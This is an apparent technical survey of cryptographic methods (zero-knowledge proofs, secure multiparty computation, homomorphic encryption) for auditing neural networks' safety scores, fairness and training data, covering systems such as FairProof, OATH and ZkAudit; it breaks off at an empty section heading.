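# Secure multiparty computation, homomorphic encryption and zero-knowledge proofs for auditing neural networks

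## What an audit must establish, and three cryptographic tools for it

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that a developer sets by training. Companies that sell access to neural networks usually keep the weights secret. An outside auditor, such as a government institute or research organisation, may still need to establish how the network scores on a safety test, whether it treats two groups of applicants alike, or whether customers are using the version that was tested. Cryptography can answer some of these questions without revealing the weights. A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a stated result came from a particular secret model. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) and fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allow a model to run on questions that its developer cannot read. Proving a forward pass (one run of the network from input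 to output) of a large model became practical in 2026, but running a large model on secret questions still takes thousands of times the resources of ordinary use, or more.

Suppose a developer announces that its model scored 90% on a safety test, and the auditor who wrote the test wants to check the figure. The developer will not release the weights, and the auditor will not release the questions in advance. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives good reasons for both refusals. The weights of a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and governments increasingly treat their theft as a security matter. A developer that has the questions can train on them, and the test then no longer measures how the model handles new problems. A test about cyberattacks may also contain dangerous material. The paper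 adds the case of Volkswagen, whose engine software detected the official emissions test from the steering wheel's position and the car's speed. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is under way.

In practice, auditors mostly send their questions to the developer's own servers and rely on a promise that nobody keeps a copy. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify such a promise. The organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark evidently shared that doubt when they tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and held back the fully private set.

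In November 2026, one dispute of this kind ended in an agreement, though not through cryptography alone. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had processed before. The weights and prompts were loaded into a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a chip that can attest which program it ran. The method adds less than 5% computational overhead, but both sides must trust the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not to collude. In this pilot, Google owned the model, supplied the cloud and signed the attestation, and some of its code could not be inspected. The cryptographic tools replace trust in a chip with assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

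An auditor may want up to three things from such a test. The first is integrity, meaning that the 90% is this model's actual score on these questions, from an honest run and an honest count. The second is that the weights stay secret, because the developer won't take part otherwise. The third is that the questions stay secret, even from the developer, so the test can be reused. None of the three tools provides all of this by itself. Zero-knowledge proofs provide integrity and keep the weights secret, while MPC and FHE keep both the weights and the questions secret.

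### Who puts in what, and who learns what

All of this starts from a commitment, a short published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. The developer feeds the weights *W* and a random string *r* into a public function, typically a cryptographic hash, and publishes the result *c*, which may be only 32 bytes long. The commitment is hiding if *c* reveals nothing about *W*, and binding if the developer cannot later find different weights that yield the same *c*. Binding stops the developer from reading the auditor's questions, training a better-behaved model and answering with that one. Hiding requires the random string. Without it, anyone who suspected the developer of passing off a public model as its own could run the public weights through the function and compare the result with *c*. This check is desirable for an open model, so *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a proof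 system for open-weight language models, omits the random string to let everyone recompute the commitment.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. In an audit, the developer is the prover and the auditor is the verifier. Both see the commitment, the questions and the answers, but only the developer sees the secret data, called the witness, which here consists of the weights and the random string. The developer proves that the weights behind the commitment, run on these questions, give these answers. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024), the developer publishes (*xᵢ*, *f*(*xᵢ*, *W*), *πᵢ*, *H*(*W*)) for each test question *xᵢ*, where *f* is the network, *W* the weights, *πᵢ* the proof and *H*(*W*) a hash of the weights. The auditor checks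 every proof, checks that the same hash appears in all of them, and counts the correct answers. One more proof can cover the counting, so that the auditor learns the score without seeing the individual answers.

Such a proof has three defining properties:

- Completeness: an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier.
- Soundness: the verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability.
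- Zero knowledge: the verifier could have produced everything it sees on its own, knowing only that the statement is true, and so it learns nothing more.

Soundness comes from random challenges. Proof systems encode a computation as polynomials over a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division all work. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If the verifier picks its point at random from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, the number Sable uses in its main protocol, a false polynomial of degree one million passes with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁴. Because the verifier can rely on a random check, it has little work to do. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the two features that matter most for machine learning are that checking a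 proof usually takes much less computation than making it and that checking does not require the witness.

Soundness and zero knowledge are independent properties, and Sable has only soundness. Each of its proofs reveals a small random sample of an encoding of the weights. Solberg calculates that after about 19,000 proofs a client could recover every weight by linear algebra. This is harmless for an open model, but a developer with closed weights needs a commitment that keeps hiding the weights however many proofs refer to it.

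Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a function of their secret inputs while learning only the output. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) describes the version that suits an audit, in which a server inputs its model, a client inputs a question, and only the client receives the prediction. Both know the function, which here includes the network's architecture. A secure protocol leaks no more than would be revealed if a trusted third party collected the inputs, did the calculation and handed out the results.

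Many of these protocols use secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking parts, called shares, that reveal it only when combined. To share the number 179 modulo 1,000, the auditor draws 634 at random, keeps it, and sends the developer 545. The shares add up to 1,179, which is 179 modulo 1,000, but 545 alone is compatible with every possible secret. If two parties hold shares of two numbers, each can add its own shares to get a share of the sum, without communicating. To multiply the numbers, the parties have to exchange messages.

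Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. The auditor generates a key, encrypts the questions and sends them to the developer. The developer keeps the weights unencrypted on its own machines, runs the network on the encrypted questions, and returns encrypted answers that only the auditor can decrypt. The developer may learn the number and length of the questions. Each side sends only one message, so a slow connection matters little, and the main burden is computation. Nothing in the exchange shows what the developer computed, and Peng and colleagues list the verification capability of homomorphic encryption as "none". A developer could therefore run a smaller, safer model on the encrypted questions, and the decrypted answers would look normal.

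An MPC protocol's guarantees depend on how it assumes the parties will behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from the messages it receives. A malicious party may deviate in any way, for example by sending false shares or leaving out a layer of the network. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) surveyed 62 systems for running language models and related models on private data. It found that most assume semi-honest parties, because protection against malicious ones adds substantial overhead. That assumption suits a hospital and a cloud company better than an audit, where a developer with a product to launch has a motive to pass. A semi-honest protocol keeps the parties' data private but doesn't prevent a false score. The soundness of a zero-knowledge proof, by contrast,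 holds against a malicious prover by definition.

| Tool | Correct result | Secret weights | Secret questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, for the committed weights | Yes | No: the developer needs the questions to run the model |
| MPC | Only if the protocol withstands malicious parties, and then only for the weights the developer chose to put in | Yes | Yes |
| FHE | No | Yes, they never leave the developer | Yes |
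| Trusted execution environment | Yes, if the hardware and its keys are sound | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |

MPC that is secure against malicious parties comes closest to providing everything an audit must establish, but it doesn't link the result to a particular model. Participants can choose any input, just as they could with a trusted third party, so a developer can submit the weights of a model it never intends to sell. The parties can prevent this by checking the weights against a commitment inside the protocol, which adds computation.

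Zero-knowledge proofs do not hide the test from the developer, but this matters less when the test needs to work only once. The auditor reveals the questions after the developer has published its commitment, which is binding and so prevents the developer from changing the model. The test cannot be reliably reused, because the developer could train its next model on it. Bucknall and colleagues raise this objection to the scheme of South and colleagues and to a related proposal for zero-knowledge audits, both of which assume that the developer sees the whole audit.

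These tools can be combined, and doing so need not add much computation. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that once a client is already using private inference, verifying it takes little extra computation. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also combine the tools, assigning homomorphic encryption and MPC to protect an evaluation's inputs and zero-knowledge proofs to verify its outputs. In March 2025, they considered homomorphic encryption far from ready for modern language models and trusted hardware the most promising way to keep inputs private.

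These tools secure the computation, but no combination of them stops a model's outputs from revealing information about its weights. Bucknall and colleagues mention an attack that recovers the width of a network's hidden layers from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.

All three ideas are decades older than their use on neural networks. Andrew Yao introduced secure computation in 1982 with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to learn which of them is richer without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs and zero knowledge in 1985. Cryptographers had imagined fully homomorphic encryption in 1978, but Craig Gentry found the first scheme only in 2009. MPC remained theoretical for about two decades. In 2004, Fairplay, the first notable general-purpose implementation, took over seven seconds to find the median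 of two lists of ten numbers; by 2018, according to Evans and colleagues, protocols had become more than 100,000 times faster. Systems for neural networks followed from about 2016. In 2017, MiniONN combined MPC with homomorphic encryption to answer private queries to a private network, and SafetyNets began the line of work now called zkML, the use of zero-knowledge proofs for statements about machine-learning models.

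### What a forward pass consists of

Most large language models are transformers. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token requires a forward pass. The pass begins by looking up a vector of numbers for every token in the text so far. These vectors then go through a stack of similar layers, each of which does two things.

The first job, attention, lets each position draw on earlier ones. The layer multiplies every vector by weight matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones to get scores *s₁*, *s₂* and so on. Softmax turns each score *sᵢ* into a positive share, *e*^(*sᵢ*) / Σⱼ *e*^(*sⱼ*). The shares add up to one, and the layer sums the values in those proportions. The second job, done by the feed-forward block, is to multiply each vector by a large matrix,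 apply an activation function to each number separately, and multiply by another matrix to return to the original width. A common activation function is SiLU, which maps *x* to *x* / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)). Before each job the layer normalizes its input, often by dividing every number in a vector by the vector's root mean square. After the last layer, one more matrix multiplication gives a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the system uses those scores to pick the next token.

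On ordinary hardware, matrix products account for most of the computation. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 64 layers, uses vectors of 5,120 numbers and widens them to 27,648 in the feed-forward block. Applying one of the widening matrices takes about 142 million multiplications per token. The layer then evaluates SiLU 27,648 times, or once for every 5,120 of those multiplications.

Cryptography reverses the usual balance of work in a neural network, making matrix products relatively easy and nonlinear functions hard. All three tools natively support addition and multiplication, the only operations in a matrix product. Zero-knowledge proofs can also use sumcheck, an interactive protocol that reduces a claim about a very large sum to a claim about one value at a random point. With sumcheck, the work of proving a matrix product grows with the size of the matrices instead of the number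 of multiplications. In MPC, a matrix product takes a single round of messages. Exponentials, divisions, square roots and comparisons need less direct methods. A proof system typically handles them with a lookup argument, which proves that values appear in a fixed table. An MPC protocol breaks them into many small steps with messages between them. FHE has to approximate them with polynomials, and every multiplication in a chain uses up part of a limited budget that only a computationally intensive refresh can restore.

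The hardest step differs from tool to tool. Das and colleagues note that GELU, a relative of SiLU, requires the most communication in MPC, but a fairly simple polynomial can approximate it under homomorphic encryption, where the square root in the normalization is harder to handle. They also caution that matrix products are easy only by comparison, because the data that MPC parties must exchange for them still grows with the model, and more so when the weights are also secret-shared.

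Despite this common pattern, the total overhead differs widely between methods. Solberg's prover takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens without a proof, even without zero knowledge. For inference on encrypted questions, Das and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly 10,000 times the ordinary running time. In their survey, the largest model that had been run under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters.

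### Whole numbers in place of floating point

Weights are fractions such as 0.7, but a finite field contains only the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, with arithmetic modulo a prime *p*. Fixed-point encoding represents these fractions as whole numbers. The designer chooses a scale, such as 256, then multiplies each number by it and rounds. Since 0.7 × 256 = 179.2, the system stores 0.7 as 179 and reads it back as 179/256, or about 0.699. The rounding error is at most 1/512. Negative numbers use the top of the range, so −0.7 becomes *p* − 179.

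Addition needs no correction, but multiplication does because it also multiplies the scales. At the same scale of 256, 0.3 becomes 77. Multiplying it by 179, which stands for 0.7, gives 13,783 at a scale of 65,536. The system divides this by 256 to restore the original scale and rounds to 54, which stands for 0.211. The true product is 0.21.

Division with rounding is not a field operation, so the prover supplies the result and shows that it is correct. To round to the nearest whole number, it adds 128 to the product, giving 13,911. It then supplies a quotient of 54 and a remainder of 87, since 13,911 = 256 × 54 + 87. The prover must also show that the remainder lies between 0 and 255. Otherwise a quotient of 10 with a remainder of 11,351 would satisfy the same equation, and the prover could turn 0.211 into 0.039. Such range checks, along with the table entries for softmax and other non-linear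 steps, quickly become numerous. Solberg counts about 700 billion lookups for one sequence of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B.

Numbers in a field also wrap around. Modulo 101, 60 + 60 makes 19. If an intermediate sum can exceed *p*, a dishonest prover may find a wrong result that satisfies the equations modulo *p*, and the verifier will accept the proof. Sable uses a prime just below 2³¹ because computers handle numbers of that size quickly. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can already reach 2²⁹, so Solberg had to bound every quantity in the network. Earlier systems such as zkLLM avoided this problem by using much larger primes, which made their arithmetic slower.

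An exact proof needs a function with one right answer, so the network cannot simply be proved as it actually runs, in floating point. A floating-point number keeps a few significant digits and an exponent, and the hardware rounds after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000, but 4 + 4 gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 gives 1,010. Graphics processors change the order according to the program and the number of requests they handle at once. Researchers who try to check models by recomputing their outputs have faced the same difficulty, according to FAR.AI's report *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). A tiny difference can tip the choice between two nearly equal tokens, and then every later token may change. The same weights and the same question can therefore lead to two different answers, both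 computed honestly.

Most proof systems replace the floating-point original with an integer model, a whole-number version of the network with fixed rules for every rounding step. The proof then holds for the integer model, and the auditor has to check separately how closely that model matches the original. The fidelity gap is the difference in behaviour between the network that a system evaluates cryptographically and its floating-point original. It also arises in MPC and FHE wherever a polynomial or a coarse table replaces softmax.

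Proofs may not always require exact integer models. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) produces proofs for answers that a provider has served in ordinary low-precision floating point, without changes to the serving software. In calibration runs on five models, the checks rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of honest matrix arithmetic. The demonstrations are still small, and a proof for a model with 600 million parameters took 450 seconds of processor time. Song lists the zero-knowledge argument for that version as open.

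## FairProof and OATH: fairness proofs for small classifiers

Zero-knowledge proofs take the least computation for small models, and many important decisions are made with small models. A bank might decide on a loan from about twenty facts about the applicant, such as income, savings and existing debts, using a network with a few thousand weights or fewer. The bank wants to keep those weights secret and cannot freely share its customers' records. A regulator may still need to know whether the model disadvantages women or foreign workers. The bank is both the developer and the prover in such an audit.

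### Two meanings of fairness

Group fairness compares the outcomes of whole groups. Demographic parity, a common measure of it, requires the model to approve applicants from each group at the same rate. In practice the auditor sets a threshold *θ* for the largest acceptable gap:

|Pr[*Ŷ* = 1 | *S* = *a*] − Pr[*Ŷ* = 1 | *S* = *b*]| ≤ *θ*

Here *Ŷ* = 1 means the model approves the application, and *S* is the applicant's group. If the model approves 300 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women, the rates are 60% and 45%, and the gap is 0.15. The model passes with a threshold of 0.2 and fails with one of 0.1.

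Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people alike. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) defines it for one applicant at a time. A model *f* is *ε*-individually fair at an applicant *x\** if *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x\**) for every *x* within a distance *ε* of *x\**. The distance ignores sensitive features such as gender. If *ε* is 0.5 for a female applicant, she would get the same decision as a man whose other details differed from hers by up to 0.5 standard deviations in total.

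### FairProof: a certificate for every applicant

FairProof supplies such a radius with every decision, plus a proof that the bank calculated the radius correctly from its secret weights. The bank first publishes a commitment to the weights. Each applicant then submits her data and checks the proof she receives against that commitment. Because all applicants use the same commitment, the bank cannot secretly use different models for different customers.

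The calculation relies on ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For each applicant, every ReLU neuron is either on (it passes its number along) or off (it outputs zero). As long as the pattern of on and off neurons stays the same, the network is a linear function. The patterns therefore divide the space of possible applicants into regions with flat walls. The bank starts in the applicant's region, lists the distance from the applicant to each of the region's walls and takes the nearest wall. If the decision changes at that wall, the distance to it is the radius. If not, the bank crosses into the neighbouring region, adds that region's walls to the list and takes the nearest remaining one. It repeats the search for each value of the sensitive feature and reports the smallest radius.

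FairProof uses the distance to the infinite plane that contains a wall, which is |*b* − *a*·*x\**| / ‖*a*‖ for the plane *a*·*x* = *b*. Finding the exact distance to the wall requires an optimisation solver, and proving that the solver ran correctly would take a great deal of computation. The distance to the plane is never more than the distance to the wall, so the shortcut can only make the radius smaller.

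The proof covers only the regions that the search visited. The bank proves that:

- the starting region contains the applicant and follows from the committed weights;
- every distance is correct, and the bank always took the nearest wall on its list;
- each new region shares the wall that the bank crossed, and differs from the old one in the state of exactly one neuron;
- the scores for "approve" and "reject" are equal at the last wall;
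- the reported radius is the smallest one found, and the decision is the committed network's own.

However, the published algorithm does not check that the applicant would get the same decision as a man and as a woman. It only finds a radius for each. A network that approved every man and rejected every woman by wide margins would have large radii for both, and would therefore get a good certificate. The bank should also have to prove that the decision stays the same when only the sensitive feature changes. This would probably add little work, since the proof already runs the network at those points. The paper's test of its certificates could easily miss the problem. It compared networks trained with and without a safeguard against overfitting, on the grounds that overfitted networks tend to be less fair, and found larger radii for those with the safeguard.

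Yadav and colleagues tested FairProof on three public datasets: German Credit (loan applications), Default Credit (loan defaults) and Adult (used to predict income). Their networks had two hidden layers with two to eight neurons each. Without parallel processing, generating a proof took an average of 1.2 to 4.9 minutes per applicant, not counting work done in advance, and applicants could check it in seconds. Proofs for the smallest German Credit network were about 44 kilobytes. FairProof's proofs leak one fact about the model, the number of walls that the search examined.

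Model size is a greater obstacle than the five-minute wait, which a loan applicant can tolerate. The bank must prepare a reference point in every region before it starts, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

### OATH: checking the decisions that customers received

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) instead proves group fairness, without making customers wait for a proof. It has three phases.

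In the certification phase, the bank commits to its model and to a calibration dataset. It sets a separate passing score for each group to bring their approval rates closer together. It then proves the model's decision on every record, keeps hidden counts of applicants and approvals in each group, and proves that the groups' approval rates differ by at most *θ*. Because the bank chooses the dataset, it could pick one on which an unfair model looks fair. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) identifies this weakness, but notes that OATH can use customers' real queries instead.

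In the second phase, which is ordinary service, the applicant sends a signed query and the bank returns a signed decision. The applicant also sends the auditor a hash of both as a commitment. The exchange takes about 0.23 seconds and involves no zero-knowledge proof. If a record later fails a check, the signatures show who lied.

In the audit phase, the bank commits to all the queries and decisions and proves that the gap across them is at most *θ*. The bank might have altered some records or used a different model for some applicants, so the auditor draws a random sample of *ν* records from each group. For each sampled record, the bank proves that the committed model gives the recorded decision and that the record matches the applicant's hash. The auditor learns how many applicants belong to each group but doesn't see their data or the model's weights.

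The sample can be small because a bank has to tamper with many records to change the gap. Changing one decision in a group of *N* people shifts that group's approval rate by at most 1/*N*, so to shift the gap by *δ*, the bank must tamper with at least a fraction *δ*/2 of the records in one of the groups. A sample of *ν* records from that group misses all of them with a probability of at most (1 − *δ*/2)^*ν*. With 3,800 records from each group, a bank that shifts the gap by 0.01 escapes detection with a probability of about 5 in a billion. For a shift of 0.0025, the probability is 0.9%, but a shift that small would rarely change the verdict. The required sample does not grow with the number of customers.

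Franzese and colleagues ran OATH on a laptop with five datasets, including the three used for FairProof. With logistic regression, certification took from 10 seconds for about 2,000 records to 157 seconds for about 45,000. The audit took around 83 minutes on every dataset, and most of that time was spent matching the sampled records to their hashes. With a 130-parameter network like FairProof's and a million customer queries, certification and the audit together took about 97 minutes. These implementations calculate in floating point throughout, so they don't need an integer version of the model. The paper's figures for larger networks are estimates. At 9.7 seconds per query, a million queries to a network with 42.5 million parameters would take about 112 days of computation.

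OATH's separate passing scores can conflict with individual fairness. If women pass with a score of 0.50 and men with 0.55, a woman and a man who both score 0.52 get different decisions. A bank could therefore satisfy OATH's test through a practice that a sound individual-fairness certificate would expose. OATH assumes that the bank, its customers and the auditor do not collude, that the bank cannot invent customers, and that applicants give truthful information.

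### Other models, and costs since 2024

A simpler kind of fairness audit applies the scheme of South and colleagues to a fixed set of test applicants, with one proof for each decision. They measured the cost of such proofs for a range of models using ezkl, an open-source toolkit. A linear regression took 0.1 seconds and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, 2.9 seconds. The neural networks took longer as their operations increased:

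| Network | Parameters | Operations per run | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feed-forward network | 3,610 | 3,500 | 0.3 seconds |
| Small image classifier | 19,870 | 68,600 | 3.1 seconds |
| LSTM (an older type of language model) | 29,184 | 950,272 | 35 seconds |
| Image generator | 1,065,747 | 12.6 million | 142 seconds |
| nanoGPT (a small transformer) | 250,624 | 51.4 million | 2,781 seconds |

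At the speed of the simplest network, a test with 1,000 applicants would take five minutes. The nanoGPT proof covers a single token, and making it requires a 219-gigabyte file of parameters. South and colleagues also suggest letting customers challenge a decision. The bank would then have to prove that the decision came from the weights it had tested.

Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, apply such proofs to an illustrative financial-risk audit, in which a financial institution must show that its credit scores come from an approved model. Their framework, ZKMLOps, commits to the weights, the compiled program that the proof system runs, and the set of approved test inputs. Each proof shows that its input belongs to that set. The framework can use different proof systems, and the paper compares two of them on a 110-parameter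 logistic regression trained on Adult. ezkl took 0.61 seconds to make a 33-kilobyte proof and 0.16 seconds to check it. snarkjs, which uses the older Groth16 proof system, took 0.41 seconds to make a 21-kilobyte proof and 0.33 seconds to check it. Both need a setup ceremony whose participants the auditor must trust, and a large quantum computer could break either one. Systems built on hash functions avoid both problems, but their proofs are larger and slower to check.

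For a 7,800-parameter network trained on German Credit, ezkl needed only 0.74 seconds, although that is roughly 100,000 times as long as an ordinary run, which takes seven millionths of a second. The paper's results for larger image classifiers are harder to interpret. Five networks all took about 7.8 seconds, even though the largest needed thirty times as many multiplications as the smallest. Scaramuzza and colleagues explain that ezkl padded all five to the same size, but they ran each network only once, and South and colleagues had needed 142 seconds with the same toolkit for a far smaller computation.

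Newer systems handle much larger models because they don't prove a long list of individual decisions. In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) proved an upper bound on the demographic parity gap of a 47-million-parameter network in 343 seconds. The proof uses population statistics instead of test applicants, specifically how far the groups' averages differ on each feature and how widely people vary around those averages. It then calculates from the weights how much the network could amplify those differences. Because this gives only an upper bound, a fair model can still get a poor score. Census figures may also not describe the people who apply to a particular bank. The paper gives OATH's time for a 62,000-parameter network as 343,000 seconds, but about two-thirds of that is spent serving a million customers at 0.23 seconds each.

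*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, the most relevant advance for individual fairness. PANDA proves that small changes to an input cannot change a network's decision. It passes upper and lower limits through the layers instead of searching region by region, so the work no longer grows exponentially with the number of neurons. It took less than six minutes for networks with 2.9 million parameters. In a direct comparison on FairProof's Adult network, it took 35 seconds, about half of FairProof's time. The comparison was a single test, in which PANDA's whole-number result differed from the exact one by 12.6%. All the timings leave out the steps that make the proofs zero-knowledge, which Zhong and colleagues expect to add only a small constant factor. PANDA allows the same small change in every feature, so a bank would still have to prove separately that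 changing an applicant's gender does not change the decision.

### What the auditor gains, and what remains a judgement

An auditor can also test a bank's model from outside, by submitting invented applications and comparing the answers. This requires no cryptography and little cooperation, but the bank might recognise the test and answer with a fairer model. OATH makes that difficult because it samples the decisions that real customers received. ZKMLOps alone does not prevent it, because its proofs concern the committed files and a bank could run different ones in its live service. Outside testing also cannot establish individual fairness, which is a claim about infinitely many possible applicants. Outsiders cannot query some models at all, such as those that police forces or employers use internally.

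Someone still has to choose the measure of fairness, and reasonable measures can conflict. Suppose that 400 of the 500 men and 300 of the 500 women in the earlier example would repay a loan, and that the bank approves only people who would. It then approves 75% of creditworthy men (300 of 400) and 75% of creditworthy women (225 of 300). The model satisfies equal opportunity, which compares approval rates among creditworthy people, but it has a demographic parity gap of 0.15. Approving the other 75 creditworthy women would close that gap, but the bank would then approve every creditworthy woman and only 75% of creditworthy men. OATH can prove fairness under either measure, but equal opportunity requires knowing who would have repaid, which a bank never learns about the people it rejects.

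Individual fairness depends on the choice of distance measure, and FairProof's measure ignores only the features listed as sensitive. If the list includes race but not postcode, a bank that rejects whole neighbourhoods can still issue good certificates to the people who live there. The auditor must also decide how large a gap or how small a radius to accept, and must find test data that represent the bank's applicants and that the bank has not trained on. Proofs of training address the separate question of whether biased records shaped the model.

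## ZkAudit: proving how a model was trained and what was in its data

Fairness proofs test a finished model, but some audit questions are about its training data. A photographer may want to know whether a company trained on her pictures, and a regulator may want to know whether a lender's training data included race. Developers often treat such data as trade secrets, and medical data may be too private to release. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a protocol for answering these questions while keeping the data and the weights secret.

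ZkAudit starts with a proof that training on the committed data produced the committed weights. Without this proof, a developer could commit to a clean dataset and train on another.

### Training first, questions later

In the first phase, the developer:

1. commits to each training example separately and publishes the commitments in sorted order;
2. takes random bits from a public source to fix the order in which training goes through the examples;
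3. trains from random weights or from a public model, one batch of examples at a time, and proves each step;
4. publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

The random order matters because a developer who chose the order could plant hidden behaviour in the model without changing any of the data.

In the second phase, the auditor sends a function *F* of the data and the weights, such as a count of the training images that resemble a given photograph. The developer computes *F* and publishes the answer, with a proof that the computation used the committed data and weights. One proof of training supports any number of later questions. The developer sees each function before answering, and would presumably refuse one that output the training data. The auditor still learns the network's architecture.

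### How one training step becomes a proof

Training consists of many steps of stochastic gradient descent. Each step takes a batch of examples and the current weights *w*, and returns new weights *w′* = *w* − *ηg*. The gradient *g* gives, for each weight, how fast the model's error on the batch would rise if that weight increased. The learning rate *η* is a small number such as 0.01.

A proof of one training step covers three calculations. The forward pass runs the network on the batch. The backward pass works from the output towards the input to find the gradient. If a layer multiplies its input *X* by the weights *W*, and *G* is the gradient for the layer's output, the gradient for the weights is *X*ᵀ*G* and the gradient for the input is *GW*ᵀ. Each matrix product in the forward pass therefore leads to two more in the backward pass, and a proof system can treat all three the same way. Finally,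 the update multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and uses the result to change the weights. If the developer freezes some of the early layers, those need only a forward pass.

Rounding causes more trouble in training than in ordinary use because the updates are so small. If a weight should change by 0.001, a scale of 256 turns that change into 0.256, which rounds to zero, so the weight stays the same. At a scale of 32,768, the change becomes 32.8, which rounds to 33, an error of less than 1%. ZkAudit therefore allows larger scales and rounds to the nearest whole number, where earlier work rounded down. As in the earlier example of 0.7 × 0.3, the prover justifies each rounded result with a quotient and a range-checked remainder. In tests on three image classifiers, rounding down reduced accuracy by 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points.

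Softmax is also sensitive to rounding. If two scores have exponentials of 0.5 and 1, their correct shares are 1/3 and 2/3. At a scale of 1,000, the exponentials become 500 and 1,000, which sum to 1,500. Dividing each by the sum and rounding gives 0 and 1, which stand for 0 and 0.001. Reducing the sum to the original scale first rounds 1.5 to 2, and the shares come out as 0.25 and 0.5. ZkAudit instead multiplies the exponentials by 1,000 again before dividing by the sum, which gives 333 and 667, or 0.333 and 0.667. Training failed completely without ZkAudit's improved softmax.

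The work needed for the whole proof grows with the number of training steps, because each step starts from the weights the previous one produced and the prover has to handle a new set each time. When a developer proves ordinary use of a model, one commitment to the weights is enough for every question. The chance of a successful forgery also adds up over the steps. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues calculate that a run with millions of steps loses about 25 bits of security, which leaves roughly 100 of the 128 that their proof system provides.

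### Accuracy and cost

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier, and on a small recommender system. They fine-tuned the classifier, meaning that they continued the training of an existing network on new data. Whole-number arithmetic had little effect on accuracy:

| Task | Training images | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy in ZkAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify 23 skin diseases | 15,557 | 39.0% | 38.5% |
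| Identify 102 kinds of flower | 1,020 | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| Identify 196 kinds of car | 8,144 | 50.4% | 49.8% |

The recommender, trained on 900,188 film ratings, matched its ordinary accuracy.

A larger scale is more precise but slows proving because it needs larger lookup tables. Proving one training step on one image took 47.5 seconds at a scale of 4,096 and 328 seconds at 32,768. The recommender took 3 to 24 seconds per example. Each proof was under 10 kilobytes and took about 10 milliseconds to check. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran the training in full but estimated the cost of proving it from the price of rented cloud machines. By their estimate, the cheapest classifier within 1% of ordinary accuracy would cost $282 to prove. At 328 seconds per image, a single pass through the skin-disease images would occupy one machine for 59 days and cost about $1,800.

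MPC would also keep the data secret, but the paper estimates that training an eight-layer network with protection against malicious parties could require sending five petabytes of messages, which would cost $450,000 in cloud fees.

### Four audits

| Audit | What the developer computes and proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship: does a recommender rank an item suspiciously low? | The item's rank within a random sample | $0.42 or $10.59 |
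| Counterfactual: how would different inputs have changed the recommendations? | Two training runs and a comparison | $8,456 |
| Copyright: did the training data include a certain work? | The similarity of every training image to the work | $108 |
| Demographic disparity: how does the dataset represent different groups? | A group label for every image, and summary statistics | $108 |

The censorship audit is cheap because it uses sampling. To estimate an item's rank to within *ε*, with at most a probability *δ* of a larger error, a standard bound requires ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²) samples. The paper's sample sizes, 600 for a margin of 5% and 14,979 for 1%, correspond to 90% confidence. The actual errors were 1.1% and 0.1%. The prices evidently exclude the proof of training. The counterfactual audit includes two such proofs, so one for the recommender must cost around $4,000.

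In the copyright audit, the developer converts each training image into a list of numbers that describes its features, and proves that none of these lists is close to that of the claimant's picture. The result depends on which features are used and how close two lists must be to count as a match. A threshold that allows large differences would flag a stranger's photograph of the same species of flower, while one that allows only small differences could miss a cropped or recoloured copy. The audit covered only 1,020 images, at about 10 cents each. At that rate, auditing a billion images would cost $100 million.

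### Other proofs of training

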